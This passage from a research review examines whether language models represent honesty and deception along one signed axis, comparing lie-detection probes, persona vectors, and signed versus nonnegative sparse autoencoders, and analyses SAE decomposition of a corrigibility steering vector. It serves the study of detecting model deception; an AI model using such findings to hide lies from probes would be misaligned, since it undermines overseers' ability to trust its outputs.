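Honesty could lie on a single axis within each setting, but that axis could differ between settings. Luikham compared two settings in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt gave the model a scenario and a fact, then asked a question about the fact. In one setting, the prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while in the other they only gave it an incentive to deceive. For each setting, Luikham subtracted the average activation on honest responses from the average on deceptive ones, then compared the two differences at layer 35.

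| Type of deception | Cosine over the response | Cosine at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.519 | 0.052 |
| Omission | 0.435 | 0.008 |

The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of 0.519 during the response, far above the magnitude of about 0.011 expected for unrelated directions. Still, only 27% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Part of the remaining difference reflects the setting, since the cosines rose when Luikham removed the direction that distinguishes the two settings. Before the response began, the two deception directions barely overlapped.

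*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) goes further and assumes that white lies and malicious lies point in opposing directions, as do lies of commission and lies of omission. The neutral-baseline test could check this, with honest answers as the baseline. Commission and omission both depart from honesty, so their vectors could easily have a positive cosine.

In the broadest comparison, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), as well as sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the others but were close to chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data worked well on all six categories, so a general direction exists, even though training on most single datasets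 doesn't find it.

To look for more specific directions, they also trained a probe on all types of data, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. They repeated this to get several perpendicular directions that each worked across types. After removing these, they still found directions that worked for one type and performed near chance on the rest. They conclude that models have truth directions with many degrees of generality.

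The specific directions are stronger evidence than the general ones that honesty involves several features. Several perpendicular general directions could come from a single difference between true and false statements. A trained probe's direction need not match the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, so removing it can leave part of that difference for the next probe to detect.

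The plain cosine between two probes may exaggerate how different they are, because probes can differ along directions in which activations hardly vary and still give nearly the same scores. In the same experiments, the plain cosine predicted only moderately well how one probe would perform on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

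Chat training also seems to change the geometry by moving sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods. Probes for factual, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. In Llama 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Even if a base model represents honesty and deception on one axis, its chat version might not.

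### Trait vectors and the default assistant

Persona vectors, a method from Anthropic, extend the difference in means to character traits. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *PERSONA* to build vectors for both poles of five personality dimensions, one of which runs from "outgoing" to "solitary". For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to elicit the trait and the other to suppress it. Each vector was the average activation on responses that expressed the trait minus the average on responses that suppressed it. Vectors for opposite traits had strongly negative cosine similarities, which Feng and colleagues took as confirmation that the traits are opposites.

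The method almost guarantees this result. A model that suppresses outgoing behaviour will probably act solitary, and one that suppresses solitary behaviour will probably act outgoing. If o and s are the average activations for the two kinds of behaviour, the vectors are then close to o − s and s − o, which have a cosine of −1 whatever o and s are. Subtracting the same neutral average from both o and s would avoid the problem.

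The model's scores without steering, on a scale from 0 to 100, are more informative. On three dimensions the default assistant already behaves like one of the poles, scoring 93.5 for dependable and 2.8 for careless, 96.1 for calm and 13.0 for nervous, and 90.8 for compassionate and 7.7 for self-interested. It is closer to the middle on the other two, scoring 45.4 for outgoing and 30.5 for solitary, and 63.3 for inventive and 51.1 for consistent. These scores measure behaviour, not positions in activation space, but honesty is probably more like dependability than like being outgoing, since developers train for it.

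Long and colleagues tested this more directly by asking models to judge statements as true or false under three prompts. The truthful prompt called the model an honest AI assistant, the deceptive prompt called it a dishonest one that must answer incorrectly, and the neutral prompt called it only an AI assistant. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97.1% of the time under the truthful prompt, 97.3% under the neutral prompt and 10.3% under the deceptive one.

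They then averaged the values of SAE latents under each prompt. In Llama, the truthful and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer, while the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. Latent values are never negative and the prompts share most of their words, so a high cosine alone is not surprising. The divergence under the deceptive prompt is still good evidence that ordinary answers are close to the honest pole on this task. If so, the vector from neutral to honest is too short for its angle to mean much.

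The latents that respond most to the instruction switch between active and inactive. Long and colleagues describe this as flipping sign, but the latents' values can't be negative. One latent at layer 16 was active almost only under truthful prompts. If it is also active under the neutral prompt, it may represent ordinary answers to factual questions rather than honesty.

The choice of centre can greatly affect such comparisons, as work on sentiment shows. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences. In Gemma models, the ten main directions of variation across both groups captured at least 95% of the difference between the groups' means. The ten main directions within either group captured only about 10%, so positive sentences differ from one another mostly in ways other than how positive they are.

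In the paper with the film examples, the same researchers used a larger set of reviews to test how much of the held-out difference in sentiment 20 directions could capture. For Gemma 2 2B, directions taken from the positive reviews alone captured 52% of the difference when those reviews were measured from their own average, and 78% when they were measured from a centre shared with the negative reviews.

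### Latents for antonyms

SAEs offer a different kind of evidence because their training doesn't define one pole by subtracting the other. If happiness and sadness were two ends of a line, with most text falling between them, the theory in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* would predict a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions.

Researchers tested whether opposite concepts have opposite directions in Gemma Scope's SAEs for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They chose 20 pairs of concepts with opposite meanings, found latents with matching labels and computed the cosine between the latents for each pair. When several latents matched a concept, they compared every combination. The average cosine was about the same as for random pairs, in both the encoder and the decoder. As a check on the method, they compared each latent's encoder direction with its own decoder direction,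 and these cosines averaged between 0.72 and 0.76.

They also searched the whole dictionary for the most opposed directions. Some pairs had cosines as low as −0.99, but their labels were unrelated:

| Layer | Cosine | One latent | The other latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases and titles | Questions about measurements and conversions |
| 10 | −0.96 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies and their influence on people's lives |
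| 20 | −0.99 | The beginning of a document | Technical and programming terms |

This resembles the antipodal pairs that Sun and colleagues found, whose two sides tracked different topics in different texts. It also means researchers can't find a concept's opposite just by looking for the opposite direction.

The result is evidence against these antonyms being exact opposites along one line, but they could still have a component that differs only in sign. Happiness and sadness are both emotions, so their vectors may also share a component, and if the shared and opposed components are equally long, the cosine between the vectors is 0. The labels come from automated explanations, and a latent labelled "sadness" may respond mainly to the word. The sample is also small, at 20 pairs, and training may have split each concept among many latents for particular contexts.

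### One axis with additions, or several features

Both interpretations can explain most of these findings. On the one-axis view, honesty and deception differ along a single signed direction, and each setting adds its own features, such as the instruction, the topic or the wording of a denial. This explains why a probe trained on varied data works across settings, and why Luikham's cosines rose after removing the difference between settings. It explains less easily why the knowledge direction of Al Zami and colleagues detected some lies that the persona directions missed.

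On the several-features view, models represent knowledge, instructions, roles and sycophancy separately, and a general honesty direction is a weighted sum of them. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be such combinations. The view explains the poor transfer between kinds of lie but does not explain why so many kinds share a component.

Changing activations can test whether a model uses a direction, but the early results conflict. *Rift* (2026) reports a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that distinguishes lies from honest answers, but subtracting it from deceptive responses did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. Luikham's vectors could both increase and reduce deception in a much larger model. Even a vector that works both ways wouldn't prove that honesty and deception lie on one axis, because adding a weighted sum of several features can also change behaviour both ways.

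For a dictionary, the position of neutral text matters as much as the number of features. The nonnegativity rule needlessly splits honesty and deception into two latents only if they lie on one axis with neutral text between the poles. If neutral text lies at the honest pole, one latent for deception is enough, and if honesty and deception are separate features, each should have its own latent. The limited evidence from chat models favours these last two possibilities. None of these studies reports the angle between the directions in which honest and deceptive text depart from a neutral baseline.

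An SAE's offset reflects the text it was trained on, so a chat model's ordinary answers may not be the best neutral text for this purpose. For example, web pages may fall in the middle of an axis while the chat model's answers fall at one end. A dictionary trained on such pages could then need two latents for honesty and deception, even though the chat model is honest by default.

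## What changes when latents may be negative

If nonnegativity distorts feature dictionaries, a signed dictionary should reconstruct activations better, or equally well with fewer latents, and the positive and negative sides of a signed latent should often have opposite meanings. Three teams have tested parts of this on language models. Their reconstruction results conflict, and the one systematic test of meaning found almost no latents whose two sides had opposite meanings.

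### AbsTopK on four models

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 latents for every dimension of the activation. At most sparsity levels, AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error and degraded the models' predictions least when its reconstructions replaced the real activations.

Zhu and colleagues give latent 15741 as an example of a two-ended concept. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The man who had traveled across" and "The woman who had traveled across". The latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This shows that a signed latent can cover both words, but not that this latent represents gender. Among tens of thousands of signed latents, some will take opposite signs on almost any two words, even unrelated ones such as "cat" and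 "tax". A stronger test would check whether the latent is also positive on "king" and "father", negative on "queen" and "mother", and near zero on words without a gender.

Six of the seven tasks come from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. Running them on two layers of each of four models gives 48 comparisons between the three designs. AbsTopK scored highest in 40, tied in one and lost seven. The October 2025 version of the paper states that AbsTopK outperforms the others across the whole suite. The slides for the paper's April 2026 ICLR presentation describe AbsTopK's accuracy as "the best or near-best", which fits the scores better.

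AbsTopK won all 16 comparisons on two of the tasks, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). In SCR, researchers train a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, then set the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute to zero and measure how much of the confusion disappears. In TPP, they zero the latents associated with one class and check whether this degrades the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

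According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), these are also the two least trustworthy tests in the collection. Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR scores from tests that zeroed many latents were also lower for SAEs that had recovered the features better. Chanin advises against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

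On the other four tasks, AbsTopK scored highest in 24 of 32 comparisons. Chance would give each of three designs about 11, so the advantage is probably real in this setup, but most of the winning margins are between 0.01 and 0.04. Chanin found that on one version of sparse probing, which classifies text from a single latent, score differences below 0.035 are unreliable even between two runs on the same SAE. Retraining the SAE adds more variation. In a comparison of four similar SAEs, a different design scored best on that test with each of three training seeds.

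The seventh task was steering. Zhu and colleagues steered two of the models towards safer answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check how much general ability the models lost. Higher is better on both:

| Model and layer | Test | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
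| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat both nonnegative SAEs in every row. The difference in means scored higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of the four settings, while AbsTopK did at least as well on MMLU in all four. The HarmBench gaps are small. The largest gap between AbsTopK and TopK is 3.1 points, and a score near 80% on a few hundred prompts has a standard error of about two points. AbsTopK's MMLU gains of more than two points over TopK for Gemma are somewhat more convincing.

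The table is also an indirect test of the sign rule. Zhu and colleagues steered by setting an SAE latent to a chosen constant, which can be negative in any of the three designs. If AbsTopK steers better, it is probably because it learned a better direction, not because its latents can be negative.

### The opposite result on reconstruction

Nelson and colleagues adopted AbsTopK because they expected it to reconstruct better, and it did on artificial data. The data combined 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, with coefficients drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, so each direction appeared with both positive and negative coefficients. Switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by 29% when the directions were independent and by 15% when they came in clusters.

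On real activations, the order reversed. AbsTopK's error was about 7% higher than TopK's on the language model Pythia-160M (0.177 against 0.166) and 8% higher on the vision model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suggest that their results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues because the training procedures differed. Nelson and colleagues trained every design with Gao and colleagues' recipe, which includes an extra loss to stop latents from dying. Zhu and colleagues describe no such loss. If many of the TopK latents in their experiments died and fewer AbsTopK latents did, AbsTopK would have reconstructed better for a reason unrelated to two-ended concepts. The two teams also used different widths and sparsity levels, which could also explain the conflict.

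Another possible reason is that every feature in the artificial data is meaningful in both directions, while most features of a real model may be meaningful in only one. If so, negative pre-activations will mostly be interference, and a design that ranks by magnitude will sometimes fill one of its k places with interference that TopK would discard.

Nelson and colleagues cared more about whether separate training runs agree. They trained each design several times and matched up the latents between runs. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both runs on a token, divided by the number active in either:

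| Design, on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active latents | Average cosine of matched directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

The last two rows are versions of their identifiable SAE. The penalty pushes the dictionary towards the length condition in their guarantee. With it, a separate sparse coding algorithm reproduced the codes more closely, with overlap rising from 0.398 to 0.472, but the SAE's own codes became less stable. The five-step encoder approximates sparse coding more closely than the single-step encoder of an ordinary SAE. It had the lowest error and the least agreement between runs.

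Allowing negative values made dictionaries more reproducible on Pythia-160M, with a large improvement for the codes. On DINOv2, the overlap barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.524. However, two runs could also learn the same latents even if those latents combine unrelated concepts.

TopK also did better than AbsTopK on SCR (0.381 against 0.330) and TPP (0.043 against 0.031), whereas Zhu and colleagues found AbsTopK better on both tasks every time. Nelson and colleagues point out that SCR works by setting latents to zero. This may favour TopK, because zero in TopK means a concept is absent, while zero in a signed latent is a point between its positive and negative sides. The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain why AbsTopK scored higher under the same procedure in the earlier paper. On sparse probing the two were nearly equal, at 0.909 and 0.906.

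### A latent with two thresholds

Wieciech and colleagues built a different signed SAE, which does not fix the number of active latents. It is a two-sided version of the gated SAE, in which a separate gate decides which latents are active. For a latent with direction d, the encoder first computes

t = d · (x − b)

π = αt + β

where α and β are learned for each latent. The gate then compares π with two thresholds:

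- If π is above δ₊, the latent is positive, with a value of about g₊t.
- If π is below −δ₋, the latent is negative, with a value of about g₋t.
- Between the two thresholds, the latent is zero.

The scales g₊ and g₋ are also learned, and a small constant adjusts the value on each side. With both thresholds at 0.5, both scales at 1 and no other adjustments, the pre-activations (2.0, 0.6, 0.3, −3.0) become (2.0, 0.6, 0, −3.0). The thresholds determine only which latents are active. The design does not subtract them from the values, so it avoids the shrinkage that a penalty on latent size causes.

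Much of this machinery turned out to be unnecessary. Two different thresholds are mathematically equivalent to one shared threshold with a shifted β, and using a single scale for both sides made no practical difference, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend the symmetric version. But the gate does need an auxiliary loss that trains it to reconstruct the activation by itself. Without this loss, 98% of latents died and only about two were active per token.

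The first test of the design used artificial data with 128 signed axes. Each active axis was positive 70% of the time and negative 30% of the time. A signed dictionary with 128 latents matched the error of a nonnegative one with 256, at 0.00996. A nonnegative dictionary with only 128 latents had an error of 0.01298, and it recovered almost nothing of the negative sides, as the theory predicts for a narrow dictionary.

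That result depended on the axes being easy to separate. In a second artificial experiment, Wieciech and colleagues packed 16 opposed pairs into two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active at once, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent that tracked both sides correctly.

### Half as many latents

The experiment on real activations compared a signed dictionary of 16,384 latents with a nonnegative gated SAE of 32,768, at an average of 64 active latents per token. Both were trained at three sites in the middle of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B: the outputs of an MLP layer and an attention layer, and the residual stream. The main measure was R², the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains.

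The signed dictionary did slightly better on the MLP outputs, slightly worse on the attention outputs and about the same on the residual streams. Its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower across the six sites. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, for example, 74% of the nonnegative latents were dead, compared with 0.2% of the signed ones.

These dead latents change what the comparison means. Converting the reported dead shares into numbers of live latents gives roughly the following:

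| Site | R² of signed minus nonnegative | Live latents, nonnegative | Live latents, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | 8,600 | 16,400 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | 2,600 | 7,000 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | 15,000 | 16,400 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | 5,900 | 16,400 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | 1,900 | 11,100 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | 14,200 | 13,800 |

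At five of the six sites, the signed dictionary had more live latents despite being half as wide, so its success doesn't show that one signed latent can replace two nonnegative ones. At the residual streams, the two dictionaries had similar numbers of live latents and similar reconstruction quality. If many opposed pairs of nonnegative latents could be merged into signed ones, the signed dictionary should have reconstructed clearly better there, although reconstruction on SmolLM3-3B was already so good (R² around 0.99) that there was little room to improve.

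The experiment does support a training benefit. Signed latents can learn from tokens that give them either positive or negative activations, which may be why fewer of them die. Even when Wieciech and colleagues gave the nonnegative SAE the same width of 16,384, a larger share of its latents died at five of the six sites. But there are other ways to keep latents alive, such as the extra loss that Nelson and colleagues used. With that loss, TopK reconstructed better than AbsTopK.

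AbsTopK had no dead latents on the MLP output of Pythia-1B either, but its R² was 0.666, compared with 0.711 for the nonnegative gated SAE and 0.741 for the signed gated SAE at the same width. So whether latents may be negative is not the main factor in how good a dictionary is. These results compare whole designs, and AbsTopK also had a different kind of encoder from the other two.

How much the signed latents used their negative side varied greatly across models and sites. At half width, the share of latents with enough activity on both sides to measure was 77% on the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, 48% on the residual stream of Pythia-1B and 8% on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. With AbsTopK, it was close to 100% at most sites. Keeping a fixed number of latents by magnitude seems to push nearly every latent to use both signs, whether or not its concept has an opposite.

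### Collapse at one site

The signed gated SAE failed at one site, the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. At full width with 64 active latents, its average R² was about zero, no better than always guessing the average activation, while every other design reached at least 0.99. Its worst run had an R² of −4.3.

Wieciech and colleagues found in their training records that the error in the failed runs usually shot up within about eight steps of unfreezing the thresholds, which stay frozen for the first part of training. They tried 12 new runs with different freezing periods and auxiliary loss weights, and all 12 collapsed. Earlier half-width runs had also become unstable, so width wasn't the cause either.

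Stability depended on whether the training procedure also reset the thresholds of dead latents when it periodically gave them new directions. No run with threshold resets collapsed, and all 48 half-width runs that trained to the end with resets were stable. The evidence at full width is weaker, because 4 of 16 runs with resets got noticeably worse without collapsing, and the records cover only about half of the planned training.

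The recommended remedy combines resets with small initial thresholds, but small thresholds may make results worse at other sites. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, where resets were off, starting with very small thresholds raised the share of dead latents from 0.8% to 27% and lowered R² from 0.741 to 0.715. Signed training is workable, but it adds a setting that researchers must get right for each site.

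### Do the two sides mean opposite things?

The case for signed latents in interpretability depends on their positive and negative sides being related. Selected examples can make these latents look more coherent than they are. One latent in the attention output of Pythia-1B was positive in text about an education campaign group called Parent Revolution and negative in text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. Wieciech and colleagues use this latent to illustrate their motivating idea, but the two topics are not opposites in any ordinary sense.

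They therefore ran a blinded audit of 150 latents, 25 from each of the six sites, all with both positive and negative activations. The sample deliberately included latents that were balanced and unbalanced between the two signs, and latents that were active often and rarely. They fixed the sampling before looking at any text.

Two language models judged how the two sides of each latent were related. For each side, they received 12 passages: the eight with the strongest values and four chosen at random from the rest. Each passage included up to 31 tokens on either side of the highlighted token. The values were removed and the order of the sides was randomized, so the judges couldn't tell positive from negative. Each judge first described the two sets of passages, then classified the relation between them as a coherent opposition, the same subject without opposition, unrelated, or impossible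 to determine.

The audit included several controls:

- 30 random pairings of sides from different latents, to show how often judges see an opposition by accident.
- 30 signed latents from AbsTopK.
- 30 pairs of latents with roughly opposite directions from the nonnegative gated SAE.
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, to show how often judges recognize a real relation.
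- 10 items with known answers, including four clear opposites.

The judges found a coherent opposition in 2 of 135 consensus items, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. They found none among the random pairings, and the difference was not statistically significant. The most common verdict was that the two sides were unrelated, and it was about equally common everywhere:

| Items | Judged unrelated |
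|---|---|
| Signed gated latents | 64% |
| Random pairings | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Opposed pairs from the nonnegative SAE | 63% |

One rare exception was a latent in the residual stream of Pythia-1B. Both judges independently described one side as plural nouns for concrete, countable things and the other as plural nouns for abstract ones.

The judges were imperfect, but they probably would not have missed a common pattern. Both correctly labelled all four clear opposites. Their agreement on the four categories was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent, they recognized a relation in only 9 of the 12 items. They could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the signed latents, or about 54 of the 150. The two oppositions are still less than 4% of those.

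This result counts against both sides of the wider argument. If nonnegativity were splitting many nameable concepts, removing it should have produced latents with nameable opposites, and opposed latents in an ordinary SAE should have looked like two halves of one concept. Neither happened. But nonnegativity also did not make the nonnegative pairs easier to understand as pairs. The audit covered only 30 of these pairs, so it could have missed oppositions that occur in several percent of them.

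Wieciech and colleagues attribute the outcome to the training objective, which favours putting two features on one latent if they rarely occur together and point in roughly opposite directions, because this saves space and adds little error. The features need not have opposite meanings. Text about Murdoch's companies and text about school reform can meet these conditions, just as "too high" and "too low" can.

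The implications for honesty and deception are less clear. The audit sampled latents at random, so it estimates how common oppositions are, not whether a particular one exists. At a rate of 1.5%, the roughly 7,900 two-sided latents in the residual stream of Pythia-1B would include about 120 real axes. The passages were also short. Readers often need to know what a speaker believed or said earlier to recognize a lie, and 31 tokens on either side may not include that. Finally, both models are small, at 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the SAEs were trained on web text, not on conversations in which a chat model had a reason to deceive.

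### Pushing a latent both ways

A latent's two sides can have unrelated descriptions and still have opposite effects on the model. To test the effects, Wieciech and colleagues edited the activation while the model ran:

x′ = x + (a* − a)d

Here a is the latent's current value and a* is its target value. The edit changes only this latent's contribution to x and leaves the rest alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For 146 of the 150 audited latents, they tried seven values of a* on 12 passages each, from the strong negative end of the latent's usual range to the strong positive end.

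Each edit changes the log-probability of every token the model might produce next. Let Δ₊ be the list of changes at the most positive value and Δ₋ the list at the most negative value. The score is

score = −correlation(Δ₊, Δ₋)

Suppose there were only three possible tokens and the positive edit changed their log-probabilities by (+0.3, −0.1, −0.2). If the negative edit changed them by (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2), the score would be 1. If it changed them by the same amounts as the positive edit, the score would be −1. Unrelated changes would score about 0.

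| What the researchers pushed in two directions | Score |
|---|---|
| Signed gated latents, average over all sites | 0.83 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, with edits of the same size | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Two roughly opposed latents from the nonnegative SAE | −0.38 to −0.71 |

The signed latents scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on Pythia-1B. On SmolLM3-3B, they scored 0.80 at two sites and 0.52 on the attention output. The effects grew steadily as a latent's value moved from one end of its range to the other. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a signed latent works as a single control that can be adjusted in either direction, unlike a pair of opposed nonnegative latents.

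The first half of this conclusion is well supported but modest. Adding and subtracting the same vector will have opposite effects whenever the model responds to it roughly in proportion. This isn't automatic for edits of this size, since pushing either way along the random directions mostly degraded the output in similar ways. But a direction can pass the test without having opposite concepts at its ends. The vector from tax law to cats might well pass, because adding it could make words about cats more likely and words about tax less likely, and subtracting it could do the reverse.

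The second half depends on how close to opposite the nonnegative pairs were. Wieciech and colleagues call them "near-antipodal" but do not report their cosines. Their matching procedure picks the most opposed partners available, which in some cases may not be very opposed. If the directions had been exactly d and −d, raising the second latent would have been the same edit as lowering the first, so with equal doses the pair would have behaved like one signed latent. The negative scores therefore suggest that these pairs were not close to exact opposites, or that the doses differed greatly. They don't show that splitting a true axis into two latents makes it harder to control.

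When Sun and colleagues steered with dense pairs whose directions were almost exactly opposite, the two latents in the best pairs usually pushed the text towards different topics, as intended. One could test the sign rule directly by taking one latent from the nonnegative SAE and steering the model both ways along its direction. Wieciech and colleagues' controls do not include this test. If such latents also scored around 0.8, the two-way effect would be a property of learned directions in general and would not require signed latents.

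## Steering with signed vectors and with nonnegative latents

Researchers can add or subtract a nonnegative latent's direction to steer a model either way, but the nonnegativity constraint causes problems when they use an SAE to interpret a steering vector. A steering vector is one average activation minus another, so much of its content comes from the subtracted group, and a nonnegative SAE can't represent that part.

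### A steering vector for corrigibility

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They built it from multiple-choice questions about changes to the model, such as whether it consents to being less helpful to users on a free plan. They made two copies of each question, one ending with the corrigible answer and one with the other answer, and took the difference between the activations at the answer letter. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

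The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the vector came from layer 14, where it changed the model's answers most. Mayne and colleagues passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, as if it were an ordinary activation. For comparison, they also passed in a vector of zeros:

| Latent | Value on the corrigibility vector | Value on the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
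| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | Not in the top five | 11.84 |

A zero vector has no content, so its latent values come only from the encoder's constants. The corrigibility vector shares four of its top five latents with the zero vector, at nearly the same values. Those latents therefore mostly reflect the encoder's constants, and a reader would learn little about corrigibility from their labels. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, gave the same top two latents.

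### Inputs unlike the training data

This failure occurs because a steering vector is much shorter than an activation, so its dot products with the encoder's rows are small and the encoder's bias terms dominate. It has little to do with the requirement that latents be nonnegative.

Lengthening the vector doesn't help. For any text, Gemma's activations have a large negative component along the direction of latent 4888, and the encoder adds a learned constant of about +86 to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes the component they share, but the encoder still adds the constant, and multiplying the difference by ten doesn't restore that component.

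A signed SAE could fail in the same way, because AbsTopK's encoder also adds constants. The match between the corrigibility vector and the zero vector is therefore not evidence against nonnegativity.

### The missing sign

The sign rule causes a separate error, which would remain even if the encoder had no constants. Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. The corrigibility vector should have negative coefficients on these latents, but the SAE can only set them to zero. Mayne and colleagues also examined the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two sets for each of the seven behaviours, and found that between 44 and 58 were more active on the negative prompts.

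Almost any two groups of text should give a figure near one half, since there is no reason for either sign to be more common. The 51.2% shows how much of the difference between two groups an SAE can leave out, not how many concepts have opposites.

The missing part can also appear as a positive value on a different latent. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from its direction, which has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 3517. If the vector contains −10 times the direction of latent 14004, that component's projection onto the direction of latent 3517 is −10 × −0.82 = +8.2. The SAE therefore gives latent 14004 a value of zero and latent 3517 a positive value, even though latent 3517 was rarely active on either set of prompts.

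Whether that positive value is an error depends on which activation the vector is added to. If latent 14004 has the value 10, adding the vector switches that latent off and does little else. But if latent 14004 is already off, the vector moves the activation towards latent 3517 and may switch it on. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility without testing it, and suggest that a steering vector may have no single interpretation that holds for every activation. For example, a vector that removes deception when added to the activations for a lie could introduce an unrelated concept when added to those for a recipe.

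### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

As a remedy, Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the positive and negative prompts separately, then subtracting the latent values. Suppose an SAE has three latents, for consent, objection and a default component present in all text. Their directions are perpendicular, and their encoder constants are −1, −1 and +86.

| Input | Dot products | With constants added | Latent values |
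|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt | (6, 0, −86) | (5, −1, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Negative prompt | (0, 8, −86) | (−1, 7, 0) | (0, 7, 0) |
| Steering vector, encoded directly | (6, −8, 0) | (5, −9, 86) | (5, 0, 86) |
| Latent values subtracted | | | (5, −7, 0) |

Encoding the steering vector directly produces a false value of 86 on the default latent and loses the objection latent. Encoding the two model activations separately and then subtracting their latents fixes both errors, because the SAE receives only real activations and the subtraction happens after the nonlinearity. A nonnegative SAE can thus describe a signed vector, but the result includes the reconstruction errors of two activations instead of one.

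This method could show whether an honesty vector mostly adds honesty latents or mostly subtracts deception latents. Values of both signs wouldn't show that honesty and deception are opposites, because a vector contrasting two unrelated topics, such as cats and tax law, would also give values of both signs.

Mayne and colleagues left the remedy to future work, and others have since used versions of it. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a small check on Phi-3 Mini. Searching for the two latents that best reconstruct a refusal vector gave the same two as taking the difference between average latent values on harmful and harmless prompts. This agreement covers only the two largest coefficients, so it is little evidence of whether the negative ones are right.

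Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, ran the largest test of how well such vectors steer. They subtracted average latent values, removed latents active on more than 1% of tokens, and kept the most positive and most negative of the rest. They then used a linear model of how steering changes latents to find a vector that should produce this pattern. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered text for the intended behaviour and for coherence, and the score is the product of the two. The averages cover nine goals, such as anger, praise and talk of weddings:

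| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Direction of one SAE latent | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Vector optimized to activate one latent | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Vector optimized for the subtracted latent values | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The method had the best score on eight of nine goals in the smaller model but only four in the larger one. Much of its lead over the difference in means probably comes from the optimization, since optimizing for a single latent also helped a lot. The rest could come from using several latents or from including negative ones. Repeating the experiment with only the positive latents would separate these explanations.

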